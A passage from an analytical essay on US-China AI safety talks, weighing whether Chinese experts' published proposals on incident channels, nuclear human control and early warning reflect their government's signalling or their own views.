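| Sun Chenghao | Stricter human control in nuclear systems | A broader military principle, reported only by Bessent |
| Cai Cuihong | Early warning between the two countries | Officials discussed it in New York |
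| Cai Cuihong | A role for developing countries | None in the bilateral deal |

The experts may have influenced the incident channel, or they may have known what officials were planning. Officials could also have thought of the channel on their own, since it was an obvious idea modelled on older hotlines between nuclear powers.

Several things suggest official signalling. The experts published when foreign attention was greatest, and People's Daily described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the summit. Cai was speaking for the country rather than for herself when she wrote that China would not accept American terms. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reports that on 1 June People's Daily welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, much as Cai had. CICIR is an even clearer case, because foreign researchers widely describe it as affiliated with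 the Ministry of State Security.

But American experts also publish around summits, since that is when editors want articles. The Chinese authors also disagreed with each other, which would be hard to explain if they were all following the same instructions. CICIR argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to effective governance, while Cai warned against a closed club of technological powers. In Davos, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for renewed official talks four months before the government agreed to them. Zhao may have been giving his own opinion, or officials may have let him test the reaction to an idea they could still disown.

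Most plausibly, the experts are expressing their real views within limits that officials set, and the published versions are useful to both experts and officials. Xiao has probably thought harder about mistaken attacks than most diplomats, and nobody needed to dictate that paragraph to her. The limits are easier to see in what is missing. In the quoted passages, no expert criticises China's government for the failure in Geneva or says that American chip controls might have a legitimate purpose.

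American experts had more room than Chinese experts to disagree with their government and with each other. McGuire wanted maximum pressure. In Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former American diplomat complained that earlier talks had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" and set out how the next ones could do better. Many such experts have worked in government or hope to return, so they too have reasons to be tactful. But a foreign diplomat who follows both debates can learn which policies Americans disagree about, and can only guess which ones Chinese experts argue about in private.

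A Chinese expert's article is therefore better evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to discuss than of what it will agree to. An article would be more informative if it proposed something that officials had already rejected, such as a mutual slowdown, and the expert was still invited to the talks afterward.
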